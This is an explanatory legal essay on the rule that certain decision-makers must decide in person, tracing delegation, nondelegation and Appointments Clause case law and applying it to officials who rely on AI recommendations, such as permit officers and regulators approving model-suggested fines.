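# Legal duties to decide in person, and how far they limit reliance on AI advice

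## The rule that some decisions must be made by a particular person

Laws often give a power to one named person or body. A statute may allow "the Secretary of State" to deport someone, or require "the Commission" to set a rate. A contract may name an arbitrator, and company law leaves the running of a company to its board. Legal rules govern how much of the work the holder of such a power, the decision-maker, may leave to others. The decision-maker may take advice, meaning any recommendation, score, summary or draft that they are legally free to reject. A decision-maker acts unlawfully by abdicating, which means giving the power away, either openly or by adopting someone else's choice without using any judgment of their own.

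Judges developed these rules in disputes about clerks, committees, junior ministers and outside experts. Officials, judges and company directors now also consult scoring tools and chatbots, and lawyers are working out how far the old rules fit these tools.

### A delegate may not delegate

The rule is traditionally stated as a Latin maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate". Joseph Story, a justice of the US Supreme Court, explained it in an 1839 treatise on agency, the law of people who act on behalf of others. He reasoned that an owner who appoints an agent trusts that agent's ability and honesty, so the agent may not pass the job to a stranger the owner might never have chosen. Story allowed a substitute where the owner had agreed to one, where the custom of the trade provided for it, or where the job could not be done without one. Agents could also delegate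 "ministerial" acts, which require no judgment.

Duff and Whiteside (1929), in *Delegata Potestas Non Potest Delegari*, traced the maxim to medieval commentators on Roman and church law, who used it to restrict judges with a borrowed jurisdiction. It owed its standing in England partly to a misprint in Bracton, the leading medieval treatise on English law. The printer of 1569 set *non* where the good manuscripts have *nec*, so the printed editions said that delegated jurisdiction cannot be delegated. With *nec*, the passage means only that the king keeps his own power when he delegates it. American judges carried the maxim from private agency into constitutional law. In *Field v. Clark* (1892), a dispute over a tariff that the president could adjust, the majority and the dissenters disagreed on the result but agreed that Congress could not delegate legislative power.

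Willis (1943), in *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, gave the maxim a more modest role, as a guide to reading statutes. A judge starts by reading the word "personally" after the name of the decision-maker, and replaces it with "or any person authorized by it" if the language, scope or purpose of the statute supports that reading. In practice the judge weighs the legislature's wish for the judgment of the person it named against its wish that government carry on as usual. The results vary with the subject. An English court held that a food inspector did not have to buy the sample himself, because inspectors had too many other duties. Another refused to let the General Medical Council hand the discipline of dentists to its executive committee, because the power mattered too much to the dentist and the profession.

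Courts apply the rule most leniently to government ministers. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943) the English Court of Appeal upheld the wartime requisition of a factory, although an assistant secretary had made the decision in the Commissioners' name. Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one personally, so responsible officials normally exercise a minister's powers, and the minister remains answerable for what they do.

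*R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* shows a limit of this principle. In 1973 a junior minister signed an order to detain Gerry Adams, later president of the Irish republican party Sinn Féin, without trial. Adams tried twice to escape and was convicted both times. The power to detain arose "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that someone was involved in terrorism, and there was no evidence that the Secretary of State, William Whitelaw, had considered the case. Kerr (2020), writing for a unanimous UK Supreme Court, held that Whitelaw had to do so himself. The legislation separated making an order from signing it, and mentioned junior ministers only for the signing. The power was also momentous, because it allowed a person to be locked up without trial, perhaps indefinitely. Personal consideration was feasible too, since Merlyn Rees, who took over the office in March 1974, considered every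 order himself. The court quashed the convictions 45 years after the trials, without asking whether Whitelaw would have made the same order, because the wrong person had made the decision.

### Why the law ties a power to a person

Accountability is the reason judges give most often. In *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, struck down a subdelegation, in which an agency passes on a power that a statute gave it. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, to determine which parts of the established telephone companies' networks their new rivals could use, and the FCC left some of those determinations to state regulators. The court reasoned that an official who passes a task to a subordinate stays responsible for it, but when the task goes outside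 the agency, the public can no longer tell whom to hold to account, and the outsiders may pursue goals of their own. Stephenson (2021), in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, adds that the FCC may have been tempted to leave the dispute to the states because companies on both sides were lobbying it hard.

Another reason for the rule is that a legislature naming a person may have wanted that person's particular ability. Willis thought the presumption that someone was chosen for their ability was strong where a person making a will selects a trustee, and weak where a statute names a minister and everyone knows that an unknown official will do the work.

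Another concern is fairness to the individual. In the lecture *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State*, Sales (2024), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, connects it with dignity. A hearing gives the official information, but it also lets the person concerned experience being listened to by another human being. Sales expects software to apply rules more consistently than officials do, with less room for whim and a better record of what happened. Even so, a more accurate model would address the concern about expertise but not the one about fairness, since an applicant can receive a correct decision without having had anyone to talk to.

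Finally, separation of powers concerns whole institutions. Constitutions divide lawmaking, administration and judging among different bodies so that each can check the others. A body that gives away its share of power upsets this division, even if the recipient uses that power well.

### What courts ask

Four doctrines come up repeatedly in disputes about reliance on others, and they test different things.

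The nondelegation doctrine concerns who may hold a power. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and the US Supreme Court (2025) restated in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* that Congress may not pass it on. Congress may still leave choices to an agency that carries out its laws if it supplies an "intelligible principle", meaning it makes clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's authority. Under the same doctrine, a private body may assist a government agency only if the agency supervises it.

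The Appointments Clause of the US Constitution governs the appointment of officers of the United States, who are people in continuing federal positions with significant legal authority. The president must nominate them and the Senate must confirm them, except that Congress may let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers. Judges can set aside a decision by a wrongly appointed officer, however well the officer reasoned.

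The rule against fettering protects discretion, which is a power to choose between lawful outcomes in light of the individual case. Officials fetter their discretion when they bind themselves in advance, by a rigid rule or another person's instruction, and so never consider the case in front of them. They may have a policy and follow it nearly always. As Sales describes the English cases, the error is refusing to listen to anyone who asks for an exception.

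The main test for company directors is the duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide for the company. Since the board clearly holds the power to decide, a judge looks at what the directors knew, whom they consulted and how seriously they considered the matter.

A decision can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a properly appointed official with a valid power still acts unlawfully if they apply a score to every applicant and refuse to hear objections to it.

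### Advice and decision

The D.C. Circuit recognised lawful ways for agencies to use outsiders, which Stephenson sorts into three groups. An agency may make another body's consent a condition of its own approval, as when a federal agency grants a right of way over its land only if the neighbouring local governments agree. It may have outsiders gather facts, even facts that settle the matter. It may also ask for recommendations. In each case the agency must keep the final decision. The court ruled out rubber-stamping, or formally approving a recommendation without examining it, and added that an agency could not save an unlawful delegation by vaguely claiming a final power of review.

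Willis compares two English cases about councils that licensed cinemas. One council required cinemas to show only films certified by the British Board of Film Censors, and the court held that it had delegated its power to the Board. The other council imposed the same condition but kept a right to waive it, and the court held that it had not delegated its power. The censors' work was the same under both licences, and the only difference was that the second council could still depart from their decisions.

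Suppose a city by-law lets "the permit officer" grant or refuse permits for food stalls, taking into account public health and the applicant's record. One applicant has two hygiene fines from six years ago and a clean inspection from last month. The city's AI model recommends "refuse". If the officer opens the file, weighs the old fines against the new inspection and agrees, the officer has decided and the model's output was advice. If the officer just copies "refuse" into a form and signs it, the officer has abdicated, even though the by-law left them free to disagree. The applicant gets the same signed letter either way, so these cases often depend on evidence of what happened before the officer signed.

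### Five degrees of reliance

The officer could use the model in other ways too. In order of increasing reliance:

1. Search. The model finds the documents that bear on the application, and the officer reads them.
2. Summary. The model condenses the file into a page, and the officer decides from the page.
3. Recommendation. The model recommends "refuse" or "grant", and the officer weighs the recommendation along with the file.
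4. Constant agreement. The model recommends, and the officer has followed it every time.
5. Automatic refusal. The model sends the refusal itself, and no officer sees the case.

AI search is close to what clerks have always done, and the food inspector who sent someone else to the shop relied on similar help. But if the search misses last month's inspection, even a careful officer will unknowingly rely on an incomplete file. The risk is greater with a summary, because the model also selects which information is important. Under English law, a decision may be unlawful if the official failed to consider something the statute required, however conscientious the official was.

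A recommendation is ordinary advice, and English courts have accepted that taking advice is not delegation so long as the adviser does not dictate the result. When the advice comes from software, Sales suggests that the human should be able to show real rather than token oversight, the authority and competence to change the outcome, and attention to all the relevant data. An officer who reads only the model's summary before considering its recommendation would struggle to meet the last condition.

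When an officer always agrees with a model, it is hard to know whether the officer is still making the decisions. Two officers might each handle 400 applications and agree with the model every time, one because she read every file and found the model right, the other because he stopped reading in the second week. The second officer may have been affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily and to overlook evidence against it. Their rates of agreement would be identical. Where the advisers were human, courts have not treated a high rate of agreement as proof of abdication. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, records that the heads of a US grant agency had accepted their advisory council's recommendations more than 90 percent of the time, and treats this as part of how the agency normally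 and lawfully worked. Some older English decisions are more lenient still. Willis cites one in which a local authority validly "approved" an officer's act by ratifying it later without looking into it, although an authority that merely received a quarterly count of its officers' decisions had not approved them. It seems doubtful that a modern court would be as lenient about software, since the officer in the English case was a person who had looked at the facts.

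An automatic refusal is a decision that software produces with no meaningful human involvement. The first question is whether the official had any power to decide this way, and only then how carefully the official thought. Sales warns that the *Carltona* principle, which lets officials act for a minister, may not extend to a computer system, and that a statutory power to delegate to a person may not cover one either. Legislators mostly did not have software in mind. In Britain, the boundary between an official constantly agreeing with the AI and an automatic refusal also affects the applicant's rights. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that since February 2026, people subject to significant, solely automated decisions based on their personal data have had rights to information, to make representations, to human intervention and to contest the result. These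 rights do not apply when a human is meaningfully involved, even if the AI strongly influenced the outcome, so an applicant can have fewer specific protections when an officer's involvement is just enough to count as meaningful than when no officer is involved.

### Arguing from human advisers to software

Most of this law predates AI models, so writers on AI argue by analogy. Huq, for example, starts from *Tameside* (1977), in which a British education secretary ordered a newly elected council to go ahead with a plan to replace its grammar schools. Teachers had threatened not to help select pupils for the grammar schools, and the minister doubted that the council could manage in time. The House of Lords found the order unlawful. Lord Diplock reasoned that the minister had never established whether the council could run a reasonable selection without the teachers, so he lacked the information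 he needed to answer the legal question before him. Huq infers that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation has a duty to make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as to check the facts of the case.

The analogy is persuasive, but the resulting duty may be easy to meet. Courts mostly let the authority decide how much to inquire, and step in only where no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. Paul Craig, a scholar of administrative law, doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that the standard can become stricter without being replaced, because a system's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once an official depends on it. Under Craig's approach, a judge might look harder at the city's testing of its model, whereas under Huq's the permit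 applicant must still show that the city's inquiries were irrational.

Other analogies with human advisers are weaker. A minister can ask an official to explain a recommendation and can discipline them for a bad one, but even the engineers of some models can't explain a particular output. Sales suggests that where a public authority cannot explain how its system works, courts may have to presume the decision unlawful and send it back to a human, which goes beyond anything the older cases required for human advisers. The American distinction between subordinates and outsiders is also hard to apply to a model running on an agency's own computers, which is neither an employee nor a separate body with its own constituency. The D.C. Circuit had no reason in 2004 to consider which presumption should apply to such a model.

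Only a few rulings deal with AI directly. McMahon's ruling concerned more than 1,400 humanities grants that US government staff had sorted with the help of ChatGPT. McMahon held that cancelling the grants was ultra vires (beyond the powers given by law) because staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had held the decisive authority without any statute granting it to them. Another ruling, in Delaware, arose from a dispute over the video-game company Krafton, whose chief executive had consulted ChatGPT.

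## Private advisers to a regulator: FCC v. Consumers' Research

An agency that follows the output of a commercial AI model is relying on a private company's product. For ninety years, American courts have decided disputes about regulators that rely on private companies for prices, forecasts and draft rules. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a case about a telephone subsidy, the Supreme Court answered the common complaint that an agency accepts nearly everything its adviser sends.

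### Public and private nondelegation

The nondelegation doctrine has two branches. Public nondelegation limits how Congress gives power to other parts of the government. A statute must supply an intelligible principle to guide the use of that power, and nearly all statutes pass this test. The Supreme Court has accepted an instruction as loose as one to set "fair and equitable" prices, and it has struck down laws on this ground in only two cases, both from 1935. One was *Schechter Poultry*, which concerned a law that let trade associations ask the president to issue binding codes for their industries. Keane, in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, points out that this law ruled out codes that permitted monopolies or oppressed small firms, and thinks such limits would satisfy the Court today.

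In *Article I, Section 1*, Yale law professor William Eskridge and federal appeals judge Neomi Rao disagree about whether this leniency is a mistake. Eskridge reads the Constitution as allowing Congress to delegate, as long as courts hold agencies to the limits Congress wrote. Rao objects that agencies then make law without the votes in both houses that a statute needs. She counts at least four current justices who are willing to be stricter. The test stands for now. Law360 reported in *Supreme Court Won't Review HFC Reduction Law* that the Court had declined to hear a refrigerants company's case that could have let it change or replace the test.

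The private nondelegation doctrine applies when Congress, the president or an agency gives federal power to someone outside the government. The Congressional Research Service explains in *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) that the agency supervising such a body must have authority over it as well as monitor it. Judges look at who controls the outcome, and a clear instruction from Congress doesn't make up for the agency's lack of control.

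A judge must sometimes decide first whether a body is private, because the label in the statute doesn't settle it. The Supreme Court has treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government, since Congress created it for public purposes and the government appoints most of its directors. An ordinary company that sells AI models to an agency would be private.

### From Carter Coal to Sunshine Anthracite

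The private branch began with a case about the coal industry. In the mid-1930s Congress passed a law that let the largest coal producers and the mine workers set minimum wages and maximum hours by agreements that also bound smaller producers. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Supreme Court struck the law down as delegation "in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that an official is at least presumed to be disinterested, whereas these rules came from businesses whose interests often conflicted with those of the companies they regulated. It held that this denied the smaller producers the due process that the Fifth Amendment guarantees to anyone whose liberty or property the federal government takes away.

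Congress tried again with a law under which regional boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, disapprove or modify them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) the Court upheld the scheme because the boards worked under the commission's authority and the commission set the prices.

The people making the proposals in 1940 were still coal producers, with the same reasons to favour themselves as in 1936, but a public body now had to approve their proposals before they became law. Later courts have mostly accepted advisers with a stake in the result if a government decision-maker has final authority, and the arguments are about what counts as final authority.

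### What the fund's administrator computed

Since 1996 federal law has required every company that carries interstate telephone traffic to pay into a fund that subsidises service for poor households, rural areas, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Each quarter the FCC sets the share of revenue that the companies owe. It calls this the contribution factor:

contribution factor = the fund's projected expenses ÷ the companies' total projected revenue

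If the factor is 25 percent, a company that expects revenue of $100 million owes $25 million, and it may pass the cost on to its customers.

The Universal Service Administrative Company (USAC), a private nonprofit owned by an association of telephone companies, works out both numbers. For the revenue figure, USAC just adds up the forecasts that companies submit on FCC forms. The expense figure takes more work because USAC has to estimate what each subsidy programme will cost, but the FCC's rules already state who is eligible, supply the subsidy formulas and cap some of the spending. USAC submits its expense estimate at least 60 days before the quarter begins and the revenue total at least 30 days before. The FCC reviews the figures, can change them, then calculates and publishes the factor. It has 14 days after that to change the factor before it is "deemed approved".

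In December 2021 the FCC proposed a factor of 25.2 percent. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit, asked for zero, arguing that the whole scheme was unconstitutional. The FCC did nothing, the 25.2 percent took effect, and Consumers' Research went to court along with a telephone company and several consumers. They won in 2024 before the full bench of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The judges suspected that Congress had given the FCC too much power, and that the FCC had in practice handed that power over to USAC. Without deciding either point, they held that the two delegations were unconstitutional in combination.

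The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, found that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance. The FCC must raise an amount "sufficient" for the programmes, meaning no more and no less than they need, and it may subsidise only services that are essential, affordable and already in most homes. Kagan also rejected the combination theory. She reasoned that public nondelegation stops agencies from legislating and private nondelegation stops private bodies from governing, so if neither has happened, combining the two claims doesn't create a violation.

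On the private delegation question, the majority found the FCC in control at every stage. The FCC appoints USAC's board and approves its budget. USAC may not make policy, and when a rule is unclear or doesn't cover a situation, it must ask the FCC what to do. Anyone who objects to a USAC action can have the FCC review it afresh.

### The rubber-stamp objection

Consumers' Research argued first that the words "deemed approved" let USAC's figures become law without any act by the FCC. Kagan answered that the FCC has already reviewed the figures, turned them into a factor and published it before the 14 days start, so its silence after that means only that it hasn't changed its mind.

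The challengers also argued that the FCC merely rubber-stamped the figures. The Court held that it did not matter how often the FCC revised them. It was enough that USAC's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given".

One reason Kagan gave for this rule is that a ratio of approvals to rejections is hard to interpret. The FCC might approve everything because it isn't paying attention, or because it settled any disagreements earlier. A group of former FCC commissioners told the Court that USAC shares its projections informally before it files them, which means much of the discussion happens out of public view. There might also be little to disagree about, because the FCC's own rules define the task so narrowly.

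This reasoning is strong as a point about evidence, since careful and careless officials can have identical rates of agreement. But the phrase about approval "freely given", read literally, would also protect an agency that demonstrably never looked at the figures, so long as its approval was legally necessary. The Court did not need to go that far, because it had just described an FCC that wrote the rules, reviewed the numbers and could change them. A later court could therefore confine the phrase to cases where it is unclear whether the agency paid attention. Software may make such cases less common, since a system that records when an official opened a file and for how long can show whether the approvals were careful or careless. Even so, agency lawyers will quote the phrase to lower courts.

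### The dissent

Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito. They objected mainly to Congress's delegation of power to the FCC. They regarded the contributions as taxes and argued that Congress must limit the amount an agency can tax, probably by setting a rate, though a cap might be enough. The universal service law sets neither, so on this view the scheme would have been unconstitutional even if FCC employees had done all the calculations.

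The majority replied that the Court had refused to create a special rule for taxes in 1928 and again, unanimously, in 1989. It also listed other laws that such a rule would endanger, including the one that lets the Federal Reserve Board charge the regional reserve banks whatever is sufficient to cover its estimated expenses. A numerical limit can also be a poor safeguard, since Congress could satisfy the dissenters with a cap too high to constrain the agency.

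Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority but wrote separately to doubt that private nondelegation is an independent constitutional doctrine. The six justices in the majority may therefore disagree about how much of the doctrine should survive. The three dissenters would have preferred a stricter doctrine, at least where Congress is concerned.

### The horseracing cases

The next dispute is over the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit that does much more than calculate figures. In 2020 Congress gave it the job of proposing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which normally deals with competition and consumer protection, oversees it. The Department of Justice explains in its *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026) that Congress copied the design from the securities industry, where private bodies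 supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission have long proposed rules. A broad ruling against the Authority could therefore cause problems well outside racing.

The law originally required the FTC to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute, and gave it no general power to change the Authority's rules. The Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that this left the Authority in charge of policy. Congress responded by letting the FTC abrogate, add to and modify the rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits now both accept the rulemaking part of the scheme.

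They disagree about enforcement. The Authority can investigate, discipline and fine trainers, jockeys and owners, and sue them in federal court. A person it punishes can ask an administrative law judge (a hearing officer within the agency) to decide the matter afresh, and the FTC can then do the same.

On 11 June, the Fifth Circuit (2026) held that this review comes too late. The Authority doesn't need the FTC's permission to open an investigation, bring charges or go to court. Its penalties apply as soon as it imposes them, unless the judge or the FTC orders a delay. If a trainer under investigation settles, the FTC might never consider the case. The National HBPA (2026), the horsemen's association that leads the challenge, has won three times in the Fifth Circuit, although the Supreme Court set aside the second victory and told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the case in light of *Consumers'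 Research*.

The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee, had reached the opposite result in December 2025 in *State of Oklahoma v. United States*, in an opinion by Sutton. The court reasoned that every sanction could be reviewed, and that the FTC could use its new rulemaking power to tighten its control, even by requiring the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. Because the challengers had attacked the law as a whole, they had to show that it had no valid application. The court left problems with particular investigations for a case that raised them.

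The government defends the Sixth Circuit's result with the example of rules that limit how often a jockey may strike a horse with a riding crop during a race. The Authority watches the video and finds a violation, and then the FTC or its judge watches the same video and decides for itself. The Department of Justice argues that the Authority has in effect only made a recommendation.

The example works for a case that someone appeals, but less well when nobody does. USAC's figures had no legal force until the FCC acted, whereas the jockey's penalty applies unless somebody steps in. In that respect the Fifth Circuit is closer to the wording of *Consumers' Research*, which relied on the fact that recommendations "cannot go into effect" without the agency. But the Supreme Court also counted the right to a fresh review by the FCC as a sign that USAC was subordinate, and the racing law also provides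 for fresh review.

In May 2026 Oklahoma and its allies asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision. In August the government and the Authority asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's, and the Department of Justice suggested that the Court take that case first and hold Oklahoma's. All the petitions were pending on 8 September. On 3 December Berry (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* that the directors of a private body with government power must be appointed in the same way as federal officers. The Fifth Circuit had rejected that claim because it did not consider the Authority a government entity.

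### When an agency passes the question to outsiders

The horseracing cases are about what the Constitution allows. An agency's reliance on outsiders can also violate the statute that gave the agency its power, as it did in *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004).

When deciding which parts of the established networks to open, the FCC had to consider whether rivals would be "impaired" without them. For the switches that serve homes and small businesses, the FCC found impairment nationwide but let state regulators find otherwise in particular markets, so the states were deciding a question Congress had assigned to the FCC.

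The D.C. Circuit presumed that an agency may delegate decisions to its own staff unless Congress has indicated otherwise. It presumed the opposite for outsiders, whether private companies or state governments, so an agency needs positive evidence that Congress allowed the delegation.

The FCC said that it still made the final decision, because a company that lost before a state regulator could ask the FCC for a ruling. But the FCC had not promised when it would answer such a request, or whether it would answer at all, and the state's decision stood in the meantime. The court therefore treated the final review as nominal. The court would have allowed the states to gather facts or give advice, as long as the FCC then made the determination itself.

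*Consumers' Research* leaves this rule in place because the Supreme Court was deciding a constitutional question. An agency could satisfy the Constitution by keeping a formal power to approve and still violate its statute by approving without examination, which the D.C. Circuit ruled out. Congress can fix a statutory problem simply by authorising the arrangement, but to fix a constitutional one it has to restore the agency's control, as it did for horseracing rules in 2022.

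### A regulator that follows an AI vendor

Suppose Congress tells a federal pipeline regulator to fine operators for safety violations, in amounts that reflect how serious each violation is. The regulator buys an AI model from a private company. The model reads every violation report and recommends a fine, which an official then approves or changes. In the first year, the official approves all 2,000 recommendations unchanged.

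A constitutional challenge to this would probably fail. The vendor's recommendations have no effect until the official signs, and the Supreme Court has declined to infer anything from a high rate of approval. An operator would do better to argue that Congress, in the statute, told the regulator to assess the seriousness of violations and that nobody there did. The operator would need evidence about the approvals to show this. A log showing 300 fines approved in ten minutes, for example, would make it hard to describe the model's output as advice that somebody had considered.

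If instead the system issues fines by itself and the official only hears appeals, the regulator is in the same situation as the FTC. The Fifth Circuit's reasoning would count against the regulator, since operators would owe money before any official had looked at their case, and some would pay because an appeal costs more than the fine. The regulator would cite the Sixth Circuit and its own power to rewrite the system's instructions at any time. It would still have to deal with *U.S. Telecom*, though a reliable right of appeal would be better than the one the FCC offered.

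A contract could also weaken the regulator's control if it lets the vendor keep its criteria secret and bars anyone else from changing them. The regulator could then accept or refuse each recommendation but not correct the policy behind it. The FTC was in a similar position before Congress amended the racing law, though it had to approve any rule consistent with the statute. The pipeline official may ignore the model and choose another figure. But an official who can't find out why the model recommended $80,000 has little basis for preferring $50,000, and may stop questioning its recommendations.

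### Whether anyone receives power

The regulator's lawyers can answer that no delegation has taken place. A model isn't a person or an institution and can't hold power. The vendor never sees the violation reports and decides no cases. The regulator has bought a tool, like a pressure gauge or a spreadsheet, and can stop using it at any time. *Consumers' Research* seems to offer a precedent, since the Court described USAC's work as "accounting functions".

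The operator's lawyers would ask who set the policy behind the recommendations, such as how much a leak near a school should add to a fine and whether a clean record should reduce it. If the regulator set it and the vendor built a model to apply it, the vendor has done roughly what USAC does. If the vendor set it, or let the model learn it from data the vendor selected, a private company has made the policy that Congress assigned to the regulator. The vendor can do this without seeing any individual report, just as the coal producers in *Carter Coal* could regulate their competitors without visiting their mines.

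The operator's side has the better argument where the statute leaves a real choice open and the regulator hasn't made it. One of the reasons USAC counted as an adviser was that it had to ask the FCC whenever the rules didn't cover a question. A model usually doesn't ask. Given a violation that the rules don't mention, it will recommend a fine anyway, and the official may never learn that there was a gap. A regulator could reduce the problem by writing the criteria itself, having the model flag cases they don't cover, and testing each new version before using it, because a vendor's update can change the policy applied in every later case. A court trying to determine who made the decision would want the contract, the written criteria and the record of updates, as well as the official's log.

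The argument that the model is only a tool is much more convincing when the regulator has set the criteria and the model just applies them, or when the model just extracts facts from reports, a task that outsiders may do under *U.S. Telecom*.

### Advisers with something to gain

An agency's formal approval of private advice doesn't fully settle whether due process is violated when the adviser profits from it. The objection comes from *Carter Coal*, and litigants have had little success with it where an agency supervises the adviser. The coal producers in *Sunshine Anthracite* had an obvious financial interest, and telephone companies own USAC through their association. In the racing litigation, the Fifth Circuit rejected the claim that the law put financially interested people in charge of their competitors. That claim is difficult to make because five of the nine seats on the Authority's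 board go to people from outside the industry.

It might do better against an AI vendor. Suppose the company that supplies the pipeline regulator also sells safety software to pipeline operators, and its model treats operators that use the software as lower risks. The official who approves the fines is disinterested, so under the older cases the official's approval should cure the conflict. But the coal commission could look at a proposed price and ask whom it favoured. An official could not see a bias of a few thousand dollars in any single fine, and would approve each one in good faith. The bias would show up only if somebody compared the fines of the vendor's customers with those of other operators for similar violations. An operator who found it that way would have a serious due process argument, even if the official had read every file.

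## Advisers as unappointed officers: Lucia v. SEC and United States v. Arthrex

The private nondelegation doctrine applies to advisers outside the government. Agencies also rely on their own staff, who hear cases and draft decisions for a superior to approve. People who lose those cases sometimes argue under the Appointments Clause that the staff member had too much power for someone hired in the ordinary way, and the Supreme Court accepted versions of this argument in 2018 and 2021. An AI model that drafts an agency's decisions does similar work without an appointment.

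### Officers and employees

The Clause covers two ranks of officer. As the Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026) explains, principal officers, such as cabinet secretaries, always need the Senate's consent. Inferior officers work under the supervision of a principal officer, and Congress may choose a simpler method for their appointment. Agencies can hire employees, who are not officers, without following the Clause.

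Revolutionary-era Americans had resented how the British crown handed out offices. The framers therefore limited the power to appoint to a few people, so that voters would know whom to blame for a bad choice.

Judges treat a government worker as an officer, rather than an employee, if the worker holds a continuing position and has significant authority. In 1879 the Supreme Court held that doctors who examined pensioners for the government were employees, because they worked only when an official called on them. In 1890 it held the same for a merchant whom customs officials had picked to value the goods in a single dispute. A position with a fixed term can still be continuing if the next holder takes over the same duties.

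The Court has never defined significant authority precisely. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) it held that members of the Federal Election Commission needed a proper appointment to make rules, decide which candidates could receive public funds and sue people who broke election law, but not to collect and publish information. Later decisions suggest that purely advisory work may not count as significant authority either.

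### Freytag and Lucia

In *Freytag v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1991), the Supreme Court applied this test to a judge who could only propose a decision. A group of taxpayers had deducted about $1.5 billion in losses from a tax shelter. The Tax Court judge trying their case fell ill and retired, and with the taxpayers' consent the chief judge had Carleton Powell, a special trial judge, write the findings and a proposed opinion. The chief judge appoints special trial judges. They could decide small cases for the court, but only a regular judge could decide one this large. Powell concluded that the shelter was a sham, and the chief judge adopted his opinion.

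The government argued that Powell had only been an aide. The Court disagreed because special trial judges take testimony, conduct trials, rule on evidence and enforce orders to hand over documents, and these duties involve enough discretion to make the judges officers even in cases they cannot decide. The Court added that their power to decide small cases would have been enough, since the same person can't be an officer for some duties and an employee for others. The taxpayers still lost, because the Tax Court is one of the "Courts of Law" that may appoint inferior officers.

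The taxpayers had also pointed out that the chief judge took over the case and adopted Powell's opinion on the day Powell filed it. The opinion fills 44 printed pages. But their own lawyer had said that Powell gave the chief judge a report sometime in the previous four months, and the record did not show how long the chief judge spent on it. The Supreme Court put the burden of proof on the taxpayers and declined to assume "rubber stamp" activity. The Court later showed the same reluctance over the FCC's approvals, but here it openly left room for proof.

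In *Lucia v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2018), the official who heard the case had not been validly appointed. Raymond Lucia marketed a retirement savings strategy called "Buckets of Money", and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged him with misleading prospective clients. Cameron Elliot, one of the agency's five administrative law judges, heard nine days of testimony and argument, imposed penalties of $300,000 and barred Lucia from the investment industry for life. Lucia objected that Elliot was an officer, whom only the president, a court or the commissioners themselves could appoint, and that SEC staff had selected him instead.

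Justice Kagan, writing for the majority, found Elliot's powers equivalent to Powell's. If anything, Elliot was more independent, because a regular Tax Court judge always had to review Powell's opinion in a major case, while the SEC could decline to review Elliot's, which then became the agency's final decision. Kagan thought this "last-word capacity" strengthened an already clear case.

A lawyer the Court appointed to defend the SEC's side argued that the SEC, unlike the Tax Court, had no rule requiring it to defer to its judges' findings of fact. Kagan answered that deference played no part in *Freytag*, and that in practice the SEC accepted its judges' findings about witnesses' credibility almost automatically. Seven years later, in *Consumers' Research*, she gave no weight to how often the FCC accepted its adviser's figures. The two opinions are compatible, because *Lucia* was about how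 much authority a subordinate had and *Consumers' Research* was about whether the agency had kept control. But someone challenging an AI system could cite *Lucia* to argue that habitual acceptance is some evidence of the adviser's importance.

The Court ordered a new hearing for Lucia before a different judge. Justice Kagan wrote that Judge Elliot could not be expected to consider the case as though he had never decided it, and that the remedy should give litigants a reason to challenge improper appointments.

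### How much finality matters

After these cases, a staff member can be an officer without the power to make a final decision. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Lucia*, would have required officers to have the power to make at least some final decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the power to issue a ruling that takes effect without anyone's approval may now be enough to make someone an officer, even though it isn't necessary.

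In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), advisers had become officers because Congress changed the effect of their advice. A task force of experts recommends preventive care, such as health screenings, to doctors. Its members were employees while it only advised. In 2010 Congress required private insurers to cover certain recommended services free of charge. The recommendations now bound insurers, so the members exercised significant authority and needed a proper appointment. The Supreme Court found that they had one, because the health secretary had the power to appoint them as inferior officers.

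### The power to review

In *United States v. Arthrex, Inc.* (2021), the Court addressed a further problem, which arises when no superior can overturn an officer's decision. Administrative patent judges at the US Patent and Trademark Office hear challenges to patents that the Office has already granted. The commerce secretary appoints them as inferior officers. At the request of Arthrex's opponents, Smith & Nephew and a related company, three of these judges ruled that some of the claims in an Arthrex patent were invalid. The Office's director, whom the Senate confirms, could not single-handedly overturn their decision.

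By five votes to four, the Court held that inferior officers could not have this unreviewable authority. Justice Thomas dissented, noting that the decision treated about 250 judges at the bottom of the agency's organisational chart as principal officers. The Court struck out the provision that kept the director from reviewing the judges' decisions, so they did not need Senate confirmation. It sent the case back so that the director could consider it.

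Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the director "need not review every decision" as long as the director has the discretion to do so. The Court repeated this in *Braidwood*, where the health secretary could remove the task force's members at will and block their recommendations before they took effect. Those powers were enough supervision even if the secretary never used them.

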